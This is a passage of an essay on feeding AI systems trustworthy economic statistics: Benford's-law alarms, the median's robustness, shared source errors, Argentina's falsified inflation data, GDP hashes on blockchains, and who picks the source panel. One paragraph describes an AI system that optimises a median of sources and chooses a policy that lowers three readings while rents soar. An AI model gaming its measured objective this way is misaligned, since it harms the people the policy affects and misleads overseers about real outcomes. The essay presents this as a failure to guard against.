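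Diekmann and Jann (2010), in *Benford's Law and Fraud Detection*, doubt that the law can separate manipulated figures from honest ones. Even a fairly good test can raise mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 10 of 200 national series are false, and the test catches 60 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 6 false series and 19 honest ones, so about three alarms in four are mistaken. A careful cheat can also pass the test. Harford notes that Bernard Madoff, who ran an enormous investment fraud, reported monthly returns that followed Benford's law. An alarm is a good reason to look for a second measurement, but a developer who automatically removed every flagged source would mostly remove honest ones.

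### The median of five readings

With several measurements, someone has to decide what number the AI system receives. Suppose five sources put annual inflation at 10, 23, 24, 25 and 26 per cent, and the 10 comes from an agency under government control. The mean is 21.6, while the median, the middle value, is 24. If the agency reported −50 instead, the mean would fall to 9.6, but the median would still be 24. Whatever the agency reports, the median stays between 24 and 25, the two middle values of the four honest sources.

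This protection ends abruptly. If three of the five sources report 10, the median is 10.

If at most f of 2f + 1 sources are false, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest readings, however extreme the false ones are. At least f + 1 readings are at or below the median, and at most f are false, so at least one of them is honest. The same holds for the readings at or above the median. If f + 1 false sources report the same number, the median is that number. Everitt and colleagues' result on corrupted rewards also requires accurate reports to outnumber false ones.

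The median is somewhat less precise than the mean when every source is honest. If five sources have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, the median's typical error is about a fifth larger. That small loss of precision is worth accepting when someone may have falsified a government figure.

The guarantee also assumes that all the sources measure the same quantity. Suppose three sources cover the capital, where inflation is 12 or 13 per cent, and two cover the countryside, where it is 30. The median is 12 or 13 because it excludes the two higher figures, whether or not they are honest. If the system is used to address rural living costs, taking the median removes the information it needs.

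An AI system that optimises the median can make this worse. Say three of its five sources track supermarket prices and two track household bills. One policy freezes grocery prices but lets rents and tariffs rise sharply, giving readings of 15, 15, 15, 40 and 40. Another gives 20 from every source. The system chooses the first policy because its median is 15, even though its mean is 25. Lowering three readings is enough to lower the median, so the system can ignore the other two. A developer could prevent this by grouping the sources by what they measure, taking the median within each group, and combining the groups with publicly chosen weights.

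### Errors that sources share

Five sources are worth less than five if they make the same mistakes. Let each source's error have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two errors. The average of n sources then has an error variance of

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If each source has a typical error of 2 points and their errors are uncorrelated, averaging five sources reduces the error to 0.89 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the error falls only to 1.55, and adding a thousand more sources would lower it to about 1.4. Taking the median doesn't remove a shared error either, because that error shifts all the readings together.

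Cavallo's index used the same weights as the official CPI. That did no harm in 2007, when officials falsified the prices or the final total, but an official who had cut the weight of food would have lowered both indexes. *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling* (Miller, 2026) describes the 2026 dispute as a political flashpoint. In that dispute, the consultancies Equilibra and Qualy applied newer weights to INDEC's own price data, so they could detect outdated weights but would have inherited any false prices. Combining web prices with the newer weights would have avoided both problems for the goods that supermarkets sell.

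Sources that appear separate can also share the same data. Cavallo's data collection supplied the website InflacionVerdadera, a research project at MIT, and PriceStats, the company that provided The Economist's figures. A system that used those three sources and The Economist's figures would have counted the same web prices four times. Adding the Congress index to a panel that already included the private estimates it averaged would count those estimates twice.

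Before counting a figure as an independent source, developers should trace it back to its prices, weights and method. They can also check how the sources' errors moved together in the past, but this works only for honest mistakes. Sources that were independent for twenty years can all change in the same month if one ministry gains control of the records behind them.

### One GDP figure on nine blockchains

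On 28 August 2025 the US government began distributing GDP data through blockchains, which are digital records that many computers share and that are hard to alter. The Department of Commerce (2025) computed a hash of the PDF of the Bureau of Economic Analysis's second-quarter report. A hash is a short code derived from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. The department posted the hash on nine blockchains, including Bitcoin and Ethereum, and on some of them added the main figure, annualised growth of 3.3 per cent. Pyth and Chainlink, two services that supply outside data to programs on blockchains, also distributed the figure. Officials told Bloomberg Law (*US Puts GDP Data on the Blockchain in Trump Crypto Push*, 2025) that this was in addition to the usual way of publishing the data.

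Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the department was making "America's economic truth immutable". The hash does make one kind of tampering easy to detect. Anyone who downloads the PDF later can compute its hash and compare it with the original, so an official could not change 3.3 to 3.6 in the original report without detection. The hash would also give an auditor a dated record of what an AI system could have known at the time.

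The Bureau of Economic Analysis measured GDP only once. If it had calculated 3.3 per cent when an honest application of its method gave 1.3, all nine blockchains would have preserved the wrong figure. In its announcement, the Commerce Department at one point attributed the 3.3 per cent to July 2025 instead of the second quarter, a small example of an error that hashing cannot correct.

A system that received the figure from Chainlink, Pyth and the bureau's website would find that all three sources agreed exactly. If a developer combined them with two independent estimates and took the median, the result would always be the government's figure, because it would account for three of the five values. Independent measurements of the same economy almost never agree exactly, so identical readings should make a developer suspect that they are copies.

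A second measurement of GDP must use different evidence from the first, such as the satellite images of night-time light that Martínez used to compare democracies and autocracies. In *Assessing Economic Data Quality*, Adiboina, Singh and colleagues (2025) recommend such cross-checks more broadly, comparing growth with satellite data, inflation with online prices, and employment with job advertisements.

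### Rivals who can be bought or silenced

Private measurers have interests too. A consultancy may attract clients with an alarming inflation figure, and an investor who owns inflation-linked bonds gains from a high one. Shops could also influence an index if they know it uses their prices. The main Argentine supermarket in Cavallo's study had 28 per cent of the market, and the government had negotiated price agreements with the big chains. The government could not stop a researcher abroad from reading a website, but it might have persuaded a retailer to hold down the prices displayed there.

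Private interests do less damage when they conflict. A retailer, a trade union and a bondholder would not all want the same number, so their biases should partly cancel, and taking the median limits the influence of a dishonest minority. Private interests become dangerous when most of the sources serve the same kind of client. Requiring every source to publish its prices and method would help, though a company that sells its data may refuse.

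A private producer can also stop publishing. According to *Real Inflation Argentina* (2017, later updated), InflacionVerdadera stopped publishing its Argentine index in February 2018 to concentrate on Venezuela. A government can hasten such decisions, as Argentina did when it fined economists who published rival estimates. Cavallo was safer because he worked from the United States. In *Argentina is an example of what happens when a country manipulates inflation*, Helm reports Cavallo's recollection that the government ignored him.

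Working abroad protects researchers, but they still lack data for the months before they began. Cavallo and Bertolotto had no online prices for most of 2007, the year the falsification started. For January to November, they used the price index of San Luis province, which had kept the old method longer than other provinces and had closely followed the national index before 2007. They could do this only because a provincial office had been doing apparently redundant work for years. Rival measurements are therefore worth paying for while the official figures are still good, because a later gap between the two is hard to interpret unless they agreed before.

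### Surveys too large to repeat

After President Trump dismissed the US labour statistics commissioner in 2025, Cavallo told Helm that he was not very worried about American inflation figures, because so many private indexes now exist that manipulation would be hard. He was more concerned about the monthly jobs report, which relies on enormous government surveys that private companies cannot easily replicate.

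Independent measurement is difficult because of the precision required as well as the cost. In a country with 150 million jobs, a monthly change of 100,000 is less than 0.07 per cent of the total. Even an impressive private estimate of employment, accurate to within half a per cent, would be useless for checking that change. By contrast, Argentina's false inflation rate was about 12 percentage points too low on supermarket goods, so prices from a single supermarket chain were enough to expose it.

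Partial checks can still limit how far a government falsifies its statistics. Job advertisements, payroll records and tax receipts should all weaken in a recession, and a government that reported strong hiring for a year while all of them fell would soon lose credibility. It might still be able to report a small monthly loss as a small gain without being refuted. An AI system should therefore not react sharply to one month's employment figure if nobody else can measure it. Its developers could instead have it respond to changes over a year, which other data can confirm.

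### Whoever chooses the sources

Using a panel of sources spreads control over the measurement, but it concentrates power in whoever chooses the panel. Suppose nine honest estimates of inflation run from 18 to 26 per cent in steps of one point, so their median is 22. A minister who may choose five of them and picks the five lowest gets a median of 20 without altering any prices. He could achieve something similar by removing one inconvenient source each year on the ground that its method was outdated, and the stated reason might be true.

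One answer is to set the conditions for admitting sources before anyone has seen the figures, and to accept every source that meets them. The conditions can also favour one side. For example, a rule that sources must cover the whole country would exclude all but the largest organisations, and in many countries the only such organisation is the state. Drawing the panel at random from a long list of qualified sources makes it harder to favour one side, but few countries have enough qualified sources for this.

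Another answer is to divide the choice of sources. Parliament, the employers, the trade unions, the central bank and a foreign university could each appoint one source, and none could replace another's. The median is then safe as long as no more than two of the five choose dishonest sources and the sources do not depend on the same records. This fails if one party controls parliament, the central bank and the unions, which is also when an honest figure would be most useful.

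If a source leaves the panel but still publishes, the developer could make later interference easier to see by calculating the old and new medians side by side, as with a change of definition. If a minister had removed the source because of its results, a gap between the two medians would probably appear on the day it left.
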